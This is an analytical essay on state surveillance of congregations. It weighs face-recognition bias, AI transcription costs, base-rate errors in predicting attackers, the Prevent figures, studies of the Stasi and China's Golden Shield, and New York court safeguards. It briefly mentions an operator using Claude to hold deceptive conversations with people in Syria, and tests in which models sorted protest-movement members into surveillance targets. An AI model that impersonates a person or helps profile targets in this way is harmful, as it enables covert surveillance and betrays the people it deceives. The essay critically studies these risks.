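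Face recognition can identify people who enter a mosque or church, although it cannot tell what they believe. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search their national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police images. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

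The differences between ethnic groups appeared when the laboratory set a minimum score for a match. The first column of figures covers searches for people who were not in the database, so any match is an error.

| Group | Returned a wrong person, looser setting | Found the right person, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the looser setting, searches for Asian people, a category that includes people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, produced false matches a hundred times as often as searches for White people. The false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At the stricter setting, the software returned no false matches but missed about 8% of the correct ones.

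The police's choice of setting therefore mattered a great deal. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer possible suspects.

Real searches are also harder than the test. The police database holds about 19 million images, according to a government *Summary* (2025) of the results. That is roughly a hundred times as many as the laboratory used, so the database contains far more people who look alike. Most of the test photographs were clear, while the police often start with images from security cameras.

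The software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

Newer tests still find such differences in other systems. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a study from November, found that one system falsely matched Indian faces nearly nine times as often as White faces, with Black and Middle Eastern faces in between. Across seven open systems, the group with the most false matches had roughly three to four times as many as the group with the fewest.

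British police say a trained operator and an investigator check every match. Such checks help, but *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that reviewers' ability to spot a false match depends on the algorithm and how strictly the operator has set it. In Minnesota, someone apparently approved photographs of the wrong man as pictures of Isaac Sant.

### Passing as a person

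AI can now pass as human in a short written conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. People chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

An informant has to do more than pass as human. Nobody at the mosque in Irvine doubted that Craig Monteilh was human, but worshippers reported him because of what he said. A congregation that meets in person also gets to know a newcomer's face and family over months, rather than minutes, and sees whether he turns up to help. A chatbot has no face or family and cannot help in person.

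The result matters more for groups that exist mainly online, where members may know a newcomer only by a name and some messages. Even there, passing as a person is only the first step towards being trusted, and Jones and Bergen did not test whether people would confide in the AI.

Anthropic's tests are relevant to an earlier step, choosing whom to approach. In the invented protest movements, models sorted people into likely targets, associates who might know something useful, and bystanders. Scores varied less between models on this task than on linking accounts, and Kimi K3 did about as well as two of Anthropic's strongest models. Such a list could save a handler time, but the tests did not measure who would agree to talk.

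### Predicting violence

There seems to be no validated test showing that software can pick out future attackers from how people worship or what they post online. The New York police and the Xinjiang authorities acted on supposed warning signs without publishing such a test.

The closest evidence comes from checklists that trained assessors use on people convicted of terrorism. Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University examined two of these checklists for the Australian government. They found so little evidence for the items on them that they saw no reason to expect the checklists to predict better than chance. If experts who can interview a convicted terrorist have no proven method, software that uses only mosque attendance and social media posts is unlikely to do better. It could conceivably find patterns that the experts miss, but someone would have to demonstrate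 that on people whose later behavior was not in the data used to build it.

A test of whether AI scores can predict who will carry out an attack would need a very large group. If one person in 100,000 carried out an attack, a study of a million people would produce only ten cases. The police would also have to leave the people with the highest scores alone, and no force that believed the scores would agree to that.

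## Calculating the cost of watching and the errors of prediction

Simple arithmetic can show how accurate a prediction system would have to be for its warnings to be worth acting on, even without a field trial. It can also quantify the shortage of staff and how much of it AI removes.

### Following a person by car, GPS and phone

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

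Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, based on about $131,000 in pay and benefits for a 2,600-hour working year. For secret pursuit by car, it assumes five agents in five cars, placed so that one can follow whichever way the target turns.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
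|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Following someone with five cars for four weeks costs 770 times as much as tracking them with a GPS device. Nearly all of the difference is labour, because agents only have to attach the device and remove it. At these prices, following 100 worshippers by car for four weeks would cost about $18.5 million. The cheapest phone company would have supplied their locations for $3,000.

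Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule for judges. If a new surveillance technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it has removed a protection that people relied on, and the Fourth Amendment should replace that protection. They admit that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They answer the objection that the rule penalises police efficiency by saying that efficiency is welcome, but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. The Supreme Court has not adopted their rule, but *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) notes that the Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police ordinarily need a warrant for several days of location data. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the reasoning in cases like this also covers police use of AI to analyse video.

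The prices are more than ten years old, and they leave out equipment and the time officers spend studying the locations afterwards. GPS made locations cheap to collect but did not reduce the time needed to study them, and language models make the most difference to that time.

### A year of sermons from 1,000 congregations

Suppose a government wants a transcript and a short summary of every weekly sermon in 1,000 congregations. The example below uses round numbers that readers can change.

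- Each congregation hears one half-hour sermon a week, which makes 52,000 sermons and 26,000 hours of sound a year.
- A typist takes four hours to transcribe one hour of speech, and an analyst takes half an hour to summarise a sermon.
- Staff cost $50 an hour and work 2,600 hours a year, as in Bankston and Soltani's estimates.
- A sermon comes to about 6,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies charge, and a summary to about 400.
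- The recordings already exist, in a language that the software handles well.

By hand, the transcripts take 104,000 hours and the summaries 26,000. That is full-time work for 50 people and costs $6.5 million.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* advertises transcription at $0.10 per hour of audio, or $2,600 for the year. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $0.0045 per minute, or about $7,000 for the year. The summaries add about $240 at the rates in OpenAI's *gpt-audio-mini*, which are $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.40 per million written. The total is between $2,800 and $7,300, roughly a thousandth of the cost of doing the work by hand. Even clerks paid $5 an hour would cost about 90 times as much as the more expensive software.

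But someone has to read the summaries. If an officer spends two minutes on each and listens to one sermon in twenty in full, the work takes about 3,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job, and costs about $150,000. The state's costs fall about fortyfold rather than a thousandfold. Most of the remaining cost is the officer's pay, so cheaper AI would hardly change the total.

The estimate depends more on the assumption that the recordings exist than on any of the prices. If an officer or informant had to attend every service, at two hours each with travel, that would add another 104,000 hours, or 40 full-time jobs. The state would need far more people than that, because congregations of the same faith tend to meet at the same time. If each person could cover two services on a Sunday, it would need 500 of them every week, and software would not reduce that number. But a congregation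 that streams its services makes the recordings itself, and a government that licenses places of worship could demand a microphone in each one.

The transcripts would also contain mistakes. Microsoft AI reports an average word error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages, but that figure comes from a test in which people read aloud, and read speech is easier to transcribe than ordinary conversation.

### Why most warnings about rare crimes are wrong

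A government that had every sermon and conversation on file might hope that a system could flag the few dangerous people. The share of flagged people who are dangerous depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the population that is dangerous. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of dangerous people whom the system flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless people whom it flags.

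In a population of *N* people, the system correctly flags *N* × *b* × *s* and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

*N* cancels out, so watching more people does not make a warning any more reliable.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's example had ten threats among a million people. If there were instead 100 plotters among a million believers, a system with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would flag 99 plotters and 9,999 harmless people. Just under 1% of the 10,098 people flagged would be plotters.

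Before the system runs, the odds that a given believer is a plotter are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by *s* ÷ *f*, which is 99 here, raising them to about 1 to 101. For a flagged believer to be as likely a plotter as not, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 10,000.

These figures almost certainly overstate the software's accuracy. With 70% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, it would flag 70 plotters and 49,995 harmless people, so about one in 700 people flagged would be a plotter. Numbers like these may help explain why the commander of New York's intelligence division could not recall any lead from the Demographics Unit's reports.

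### Listing worshippers instead of plotters

Now suppose the government wants the names of everyone who worships regularly, and 100,000 of the million do. Its software is worse this time, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Finding plotters | Listing regular worshippers |
|---|---|---|
| People sought, out of one million | 100 | 100,000 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
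| Correct flags | 99 | 90,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,999 | 45,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1% | 67% |

The software is worse by both measures, but two in three of its flags are right because the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 18, which raises them to 2 to 1.

The state can also improve this list by looking again the next week. If the errors in different weeks are independent, and officials keep only the people flagged in both weeks, the list shrinks to 81,000 worshippers and 2,250 others, which makes it 97% right. Real errors are not fully independent, because someone who lives next door to a mosque will walk past its camera every week. But regular worship happens repeatedly and in a known place, so officers can easily check a doubtful case, which they cannot do with a predicted bombing.

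Being few in number therefore does little to protect believers from being listed. The officials in southern Xinjiang who detained most of the people their platform flagged would probably have accepted 45,000 errors.

### A check against the British figures

Britain's Prevent programme tries to find people who may be drawn into terrorism before they commit a crime, and publishes its figures. Schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have a legal duty to help. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers assess each referral and pass on the ones that worry them to a Channel panel, a local committee that can include teachers, social workers and health staff. Any support the panel offers is voluntary, and a referral does not lead to a criminal record.

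Henrys reports in *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent* that Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, concerning 9,957 people, in the year to September 2025. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* covers the later stages of the process.

| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 10,293 | 100% |
| Discussed by a panel | 2,159 | 21% |
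| Adopted as a case | 1,810 | 18% |
| Consented to support | about 1,000 | about 10% |

An adoption rate of 18% looks far better than the 1% in the plotter example, partly because a teacher, police officer or relative had already noticed something in most cases. The base rate among the people referred was therefore much higher than in a scan of the whole population. Adoption also requires much less than a plot. According to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), a panel may adopt someone just to find out whether there is a problem. Officials now count a case as adopted before the person consents, according to the same release, so the new rate is not comparable with the earlier average of 9%.

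The other 82% are not all false positives either. The police close some referrals because the person is already getting help or is too dangerous for a voluntary programme, and they close others by mistake. Teachers and others had referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times before he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and each time officials closed the case because he had no clear ideology. Anderson (2025) reviewed the handling of his case and that of Ali Harbi Ali, who had been through Channel years before he murdered the MP David Amess in 2021.

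Prevent covers every ideology, so its totals are weak evidence about Muslims in particular. Only 860 of the year's referrals (8%) concerned Islamist extremism, against 2,103 (20%) for the extreme right, and in 56% officials identified no ideology. The Bingham Centre's *Counter-Terrorism Commission Calls for Overhaul of Prevent and Tighter Definition of Terrorism* (2025) reports that an independent commission said in November 2025 that about 90% of people referred are turned away because they have no obvious ideology. The lack of an ideology can't be the whole reason, because in the Home Office's figures for the year to March 2025, panels adopted only 26% of referrals about Islamist extremism and 34% of those about the extreme right, compared with 7% of those without an ideology.

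The 2021 census counted about 3.9 million Muslims in England and Wales. If software replaced the teachers and scanned this whole population with a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 39,000 people, nearly four times the number referred to Prevent that year for any reason. The Home Office says it is testing new ways to spot people at risk of radicalisation online. If that comes to mean automatically scanning large numbers of people, the base rate among those flagged will fall towards that of the general population.

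### Whether better data or human review solves the problem

Better data could help a great deal in principle. Suppose the police add a second test, as good as the first and independent of it, and flag only the people whom both tests identify as plotters. Among the million believers, they would then flag 98 plotters and 100 harmless people, so about half the flags would be right.

Several signs on the New York police checklist, such as growing a beard and giving up alcohol, can have the same harmless cause, so they are not independent tests. If the second test also flags half the harmless people flagged by the first, about 5,000 of them remain and fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. A second test helps most if it detects conduct closer to violence, such as buying detonators. Police who have that kind of evidence can usually start from it and don't need to screen everyone of a particular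 faith.

Human review is the more practical response. In the first example, if officers spend 20 hours on each of the 10,098 flags, talking to people and checking records, the work takes about 202,000 hours. This would occupy 78 officers for a year and cost about $10 million, which a rich country could afford to catch 99 plotters. With the weaker system (70% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate), 385 officers would need a year to examine about 50,000 people and find 70 plotters.

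The officers would also make mistakes. If they correctly cleared 95% of the harmless people and recognised 90% of the plotters, they would be left with 89 plotters and 500 harmless people, and would still have to decide what to do about all 589. Following them by car for four weeks would cost $109 million at Bankston and Soltani's prices. Phone data is far cheaper, but it shows where people go, not what they are planning.

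Prevent's reviewers already find this work hard. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found in *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) that the 159 panels were discussing more borderline cases, which raises the risk that different places will treat similar people differently. It also found evidence that the programme helps the people it supports, but considers any effect on the amount of terrorism inherently difficult to prove.

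Incentives also increase the number of referrals. Patel reports in *Statutory Prevent duty led to ‘over-reporting’ of referrals in colleges, review finds* that the independent commission found staff refer students "when in doubt". That is understandable, since a teacher may be held responsible for failing to refer a future attacker, while an unnecessary referral has few consequences for the teacher, though it can have more for the student. The Children's Commissioner found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 closed without going any further.

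A state could also have AI do the reviewing. That would save hours, but a second model that reads the same messages as the first has no new information and will tend to make the same mistakes. In a human review, the officer often learns the most useful information from someone who knows the suspect.

### What frightened people hide

The calculations so far don't account for people changing their behavior because the state is watching. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more a ruler frightens people, the more reason they have to feign loyalty, and the less he knows about who really supports him. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

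Another economist, Timur Kuran, used the same idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why almost everyone failed to foresee the revolutions of 1989. In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting openly before he will join in. In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, the first protests alone, because 10% is not enough to bring out anyone else. If the second person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, he joins the first, the two of them bring out the third, and the protest grows to nine people. Until the protest spread, a police informant would have counted one dissident in both cases. The Stasi likewise had a good count of the activists in June 1989 but no idea how many others would march in October.

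AI could weaken this protection by analysing what people write and do when they think no one is watching. Private messages, searches and night-time movements probably reveal more about people's loyalty than applause at a rally does. Even a rough estimate of how many citizens are feigning loyalty would be useful to a ruler worried about unrest.

Some obstacles to predicting disloyalty have little to do with how fast a model can read. A model needs examples of disloyal people whose real views the state knows. Where people are afraid to speak openly, those are mostly people the state has already caught, so the model may become good at finding others like them and miss those who hide better. The point at which someone would join a protest is even harder to measure, because a person who has never seen a crowd in the street may not know whether he would join one. People also change their behavior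 once they learn what the software monitors. Police can treat hiding as suspicious, as they did in Xinjiang with residents who gave up their smartphones, but many people stop using a phone for ordinary reasons, and flagging them adds false positives.

Hiding protects a believer's opinions better than it protects religious life, because a person can keep a faith secret for decades but a congregation has to meet. A government that only wants the mosque empty doesn't need to know what its former worshippers think, but one that fears revolt does. If its citizens come to believe that software reads every private message, they will start feigning loyalty in those messages too, making them less useful to the government.

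## Surveys and statistical studies of the effects of surveillance

Wintrobe and Kuran explained why frightened people would hide what they think, but their arguments are theoretical. Interviews and household surveys give some evidence of how surveillance affects the people a state watches. Chinese records of police spending and arrests bear on whether a government that can watch people more cheaply arrests more of them. Most of this research covers whole populations rather than believers specifically, so it can only suggest what happens to a congregation.

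### Interviews with Muslims in New York

*Mapping Muslims* (2013) is based on interviews with 57 Muslims about the effects of police surveillance. They included imams, students, business owners and former police intelligence officers, and all 57 said surveillance had affected them badly in some way. MACLC, CLEAR and AALDEF, three civil rights groups that work with Muslim or Asian New Yorkers, conducted the interviews.

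Some people had stopped going to the mosque. Ahsan Samad, 26, stopped after two detectives came to his door and questioned him about what he did online. Another man stayed away for a year after learning that a friend he had made there was an undercover officer. Many of the changes were smaller. The imam of a large Bronx mosque said that people now came, prayed and left, and no longer planned things like Sunday school trips. Other imams avoided private consultations because they couldn't tell whether a question was sincere or came from an informant.

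People also became careful about what they said. One hookah bar owner would not show Al Jazeera because it might start his customers talking about politics, and he never knew who was listening. A leaked document from the police's Demographics Unit records that a restaurant owner had banned the channel for fear of attracting police attention. The document is better evidence of a chilling effect than most of the interviews, because the officers who wrote it had no reason to exaggerate the harm they were doing.

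Nearly all the interviewees thought they knew an informant or undercover officer, but their reasons contradicted each other. Some suspected people who seemed very devout, and others suspected regular worshippers who did not seem devout enough. Two admitted they had suspected the wrong person. One had warned others about a newcomer who suddenly became very active in running the mosque, and later found out that the man had lost his job and had time to spare.

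Some interviewees hesitated to go to the police even about a stolen phone or a hate crime. This reluctance can also hurt the police, who need tips from the same people. Worshippers in Irvine reported Craig Monteilh when he talked about violent jihad, but a congregation that distrusts the authorities might keep quiet about a real plotter.

The 57 interviewees are not a representative sample. The three groups found them through their own contacts and told them what the research was about, so people harmed by surveillance had more reason to take part. Fear may have kept others away, since many business owners named in the leaked documents refused to comment. The interviews also took place after newspapers had reported on the programme, so they record the effects of knowing about surveillance. A secret programme might have had much weaker effects until someone exposed it.

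Without a comparison group, the interviews can't separate the effects of the New York police from those of the FBI, which was questioning Muslims in much the same way. A survey could compare worshippers at mosques named in the leaked documents with worshippers at other mosques. This comparison might still understate the harm, because many Muslims in the city assumed that the police were watching every mosque.

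### Informants and trust in East Germany

East Germany provides something closer to a comparison group. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) tested whether people who had lived among more informants trusted others less after reunification. Across all the counties in their data, people in places with more informants were slightly more trusting, but this simple comparison can mislead because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that already differed from the rest.

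Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties could have similar economies and histories but different numbers of informants, because each Stasi district office decided for itself how heavily to recruit, while the government in Berlin set almost all other policy. The researchers used a household survey to follow people according to where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

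They also predicted each county's share of informants from the average in the rest of its district, and used that prediction instead of the actual share. This is meant to remove differences caused by conditions in the county itself, such as an unusually rebellious town. As a check, they compared the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s and found no systematic differences in religion, voting or unemployment.

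The average county had 38 informants per 10,000 people. This count leaves out people who only lent the Stasi a flat or a telephone, but including them did not change the conclusions. The table shows the estimated effect of 14 more informants per 10,000 people (one standard deviation).

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of 14 more informants per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
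| Share intending to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |

The loss of trust would move someone in the middle of the scale to roughly the 46th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but the survey did not include a question about trust in strangers until 2003, more than thirteen years after the Stasi closed. The loss of income is about the same as that expected from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.

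Interest in politics was lower immediately after reunification, and the effects on income and unemployment appeared by the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues take the early effect as a sign that the damage came from living under the Stasi rather than from later revelations about it. Allowing for the number of political arrests in each county barely changed the results, so informants seem to have done harm even where they did not lead to more arrests.

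The method depends on fairly small differences. Counties on opposite sides of a district border differed by an average of 15 informants per 10,000 people, but neighbouring counties within the same district also differed by 12. When the researchers allowed for having only 14 districts to compare, the effect on self-employment was no longer statistically clear. This adjustment weakened the other effects less. In the final version of the study, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) again report persistently lower trust where there had been more informants.

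Everyone in the study had lived under the Stasi, so it can compare the effects of more and fewer informants but cannot measure the total damage. It also doesn't separate churchgoers from everyone else. Churchgoers may have lost more trust because the Stasi paid their churches special attention, or less because the churches gave them somewhere to talk.

### Whether cameras damage trust as informants do

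Unlike digital surveillance, in-person surveillance relies on informants who betray people they know. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) examined the effects of this difference in a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two universities in northern and western China. The results suggested that both kinds of surveillance discourage people from taking part in civic life, but that digital surveillance is less likely to reduce their trust in each other or in the regime.

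Students may react differently from members of a watched church. But if the result holds more widely, members of a congregation watched only by software might stay friends but stop talking about politics. The government would then lose less public support than East Germany did through the Stasi's methods, so it would have less reason to limit its surveillance.

Language models make the two kinds of surveillance harder to tell apart. The operator who used Claude to keep up conversations with people in Syria was using software to do part of a handler's work. People who discovered such a deception might become as wary of strangers online as New York worshippers became of new converts.

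Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risks of disobeying. A believer who stays at home when cameras first appear outside a church might return a year later if nothing has happened to those who kept going, though this is much less likely where the police act on what the cameras record.

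### The Golden Shield and political prisoners

A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from everyone else can keep the public quiet by spending on welfare and services for all. Once surveillance reveals who the opponents are, it may be cheaper to arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu (2020) therefore predicted in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less welfare spending, and tested this on China's Golden Shield Project.

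The Chinese police introduced the Golden Shield in stages, so Xu could compare places that had it with places that did not yet. The first stage connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and about 280 had not.

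Xu compared changes in local spending on police, prosecutors and courts between counties with and without the new system. This removes the effect of permanent differences between counties, but assumes that spending in both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. Spending rose 11.6% more in counties with the system. Two other methods, which adjust differently for earlier spending, gave estimates of 3.6% and 6.9%. Some of this money would have paid for ordinary policing, so spending is only a rough measure of repression.

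The second stage put surveillance cameras in the streets of 660 pilot counties, in waves that ended in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu measured arrests with a list of political prisoners that a US congressional commission compiles from the work of human rights groups. Pilot counties each arrested about 0.1 more listed prisoners a year than other counties. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, because the average was only 0.13. The absolute increase is small, about 60 more people a year across all 660 counties.

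The increase persisted when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression was heaviest. By 2017, however, police in the pilot counties were arresting no more people than police in the other counties. Xu suggests that they may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilot was meant to be a model for them.

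Welfare spending grew less in counties that had completed the first stage, as Xu predicted. The results for the camera counties are less convincing. The number of hospital beds grew 2.4% less there than elsewhere, but the cameras had no clear effect on school enrolment or the number of welfare centres. Harvests also did worse, which Xu treats as a sign of lower government support for farming, although harvests depend on many other things.

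### Face recognition and protest

Police tend to buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is not affected by police purchases. According to MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the researchers combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts.

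"AI-tocracy" found that Chinese police bought more face-recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it, in the three months after local unrest. In prefectures where the police already had more of this software, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. AI bought by other parts of the government did not have this effect, which suggests that the effect came from the policing software rather than from the wealth of places that can afford AI.

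Police agencies that bought more face recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI eases the limit that staffing places on surveillance. It is compatible with Pei's view that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour, because police hiring figures leave out the neighbourhood committees and unpaid informants he counted.

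Beraja and colleagues measure unrest using news reports. A drop in reported protests could mean that people were afraid, that police had stopped the organisers early, or that the local media had become more cautious. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found that two years after a firm's first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such contracts also tripled the chance that a firm would begin exporting. A Chinese city's response to a protest can therefore make surveillance software easier for other governments to buy.

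Surveillance may sometimes increase protest. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a mathematical model in which surveillance frightens people because they expect a well-informed government to repress more. But when people also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and so increase dissent. In Birmingham, the discovery of Project Champion's cameras brought residents together in protest, though they ran far less risk than protesters in China.

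### Whether surveillance replaces mass violence

A government that knows exactly who its opponents are has less reason to hurt anyone else. Xu cites research by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, who found that communist Bulgaria replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression because its security service could collect more detailed information about individuals. The political scientist Sheena Greitens has made a similar argument. On this view, early arrests can prevent a protest from growing until soldiers break it up by force.

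The history of East Germany partly fits this argument. The state jailed pastors in the 1950s and later relied more on informants. But its leaders had also become more worried about their reputation in the West, so better information may not explain the change. Lichter and colleagues found no systematic link between the number of informants in a county and the number of political arrests there between 1984 and 1988. If informants had clearly replaced arrests, counties with more informants should have had fewer arrests.

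Xu's results show arrests rising, but they do not contradict the argument either, because mass violence was rare in most of the Chinese counties in the study and surveillance had little of it to replace. Xu accepts that a ruler who arrests people early may not need to use troops against a crowd. Surveillance could therefore lead a government to arrest more people and kill fewer.

Xinjiang is a much harder case for the argument, because its government introduced detailed surveillance and mass detention at about the same time. Xu's list of political prisoners is too incomplete to capture a campaign on that scale. It contains 4,531 usable records of detentions across China between 2006 and 2017. In one week of June 2017, officials in southern Xinjiang sent more than three times that number of people to the camps.

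Officials in Konasheher county detained more than twice as many people as the software had picked out, so if the software was meant to spare people who posed no threat, it did not work. This weakens the argument that without it the government would have detained even more people, or killed them.

The government's aim probably matters more than the quality of its information. Bulgaria's security service used what it learned to pick out individual opponents, so knowing more could protect everyone else. Officials in Xinjiang treated ordinary prayer as a warning sign, so better information gave them more people to suspect. But the two cases differ in many other ways, and we can't know how many people would have suffered in either campaign if the government had had worse information.

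## Laws, courts and inspectors as safeguards

Democracies use laws, courts and inspectors to limit the aims officials may pursue. A rule against watching people for their faith is tested when officials want to break it. New York's rules faced that test after a terrorist attack, and a court order protecting some American churches faced it when the government was determined to carry out immigration raids.

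### New York's Handschu rules

In 1971 the lawyer Barbara Handschu and other activists sued the NYPD over its spying on political groups. In 1985 Judge Charles Haight approved a consent decree in the case, which is a settlement that a judge can enforce. Under the decree, police needed two things to investigate political activity: specific information about a crime, and approval from a panel of two senior police officials and a civilian chosen by the mayor.

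David Cohen, the police intelligence chief, made a serious case for loosening the decree after September 2001. He argued that a plotter may do nothing illegal until shortly before an attack. Haight accepted this argument in 2003. The new rules, modelled on the FBI's, let police open an investigation on weaker information and left approval to police commanders. They also let officers look for terrorism in any place open to the public, on the same terms as any other visitor.

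That February, police asked arrested anti-war protesters about their political views and wrote the answers on a form. When Haight found out, he made the new rules part of a court order so that he could enforce them.

For Muslims, the permission to visit public places mattered more. Anyone can walk into a café, so the department could send rakers there without suspecting anybody. In 2003 each visit took an officer an afternoon, which limited the number of visits. Many congregations now stream their services publicly, and software could monitor all of them under the same permission.

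The Handschu decree did not stop the police from creating the Demographics Unit, but it helped to expose how little the unit achieved. Because the Handschu case was still open in 2012, the plaintiffs' lawyers could question Assistant Chief Galati about the unit under oath.

### The audit of 2016

In 2013, partly because of the leaks about the unit, New York's city council created an inspector general for the police, over the mayor's veto. In August 2016 the inspector general published an audit of a sample of investigations that the police had closed between 2010 and 2015. More than 95% of these cases involved Muslims or activity connected with Islam.

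According to the ACLU's summary of the audit, in more than half the cases police kept investigating and using informants and undercover officers after their approval had expired. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, was suing the department over the same surveillance. Some files contained no reason for extending an investigation that had turned up no reasonable indication of wrongdoing.

The audit also found that the police always had enough information to open a case. The ACLU disputes this because its lawyers had seen police records that often showed no valid reason for doing so. The inspectors had less at stake than the ACLU, but their finding offers limited reassurance because the threshold was low. A police force can meet it in every case while looking for suspects almost entirely within one faith.

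Until this audit, the police had mostly checked their own compliance. Expired approvals are among the easiest breaches to notice, so if police lawyers let them pass for years, they were probably no stricter about harder questions, such as whether a case needed an informant. The rules still forced the police to record dates and reasons, and without those records the inspectors would have had little to audit. The inspectors could not have caught the rakers through these records, because the police never opened a case for most of the rakers' visits.

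In January 2016 the police and the plaintiffs proposed a settlement that would put a civilian lawyer on the committee that reviews investigations. Judge Haight rejected it that October, after reading the audit, because he thought the civilian would have too little power. He approved a stronger version in March 2017. It sets time limits on investigations and bars those in which race, religion or ethnicity is a substantial or motivating factor. The civilian must report systematic violations to the judge, and the mayor cannot abolish the post without the judge's consent. But the mayor still chooses the civilian, and the committee meets in private, so the public has little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

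### Getting into court

People outside the police can usually enforce a rule only by suing. American courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which means a definite harm that the defendant caused. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court turned away activists who said that the army's surveillance of civilians discouraged them from speaking out, holding by five votes to four that this chilling effect was not enough by itself. In 2013 it turned away lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls but could not prove it. A government can therefore prevent courts from reviewing its surveillance by keeping it secret.

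The Arizona churches that sued over the Sanctuary informants established standing because they could cite lost members and a Bible study group that had closed. But in 1990 the trial judge held that the government may send informants into churches without a warrant, as long as it acts in good faith and the informants do not go beyond what the congregation has invited them to do.

*Hassan v. City of New York* made it easier to sue over surveillance based on religion. Syed Farhaj Hassan, a US Army reservist, and other New Jersey Muslims sued the city in 2012 because the NYPD had watched them. A judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought any harm came from the Associated Press, which had published the police documents. In October 2015 an appeals court reversed the dismissal. It held that unequal treatment is itself an injury, and that police who single out a religion must justify doing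 so even if they sincerely want to prevent terrorism. The city settled in 2018 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to base surveillance on religion, and paid $75,000 in damages and about $950,000 in legal fees.

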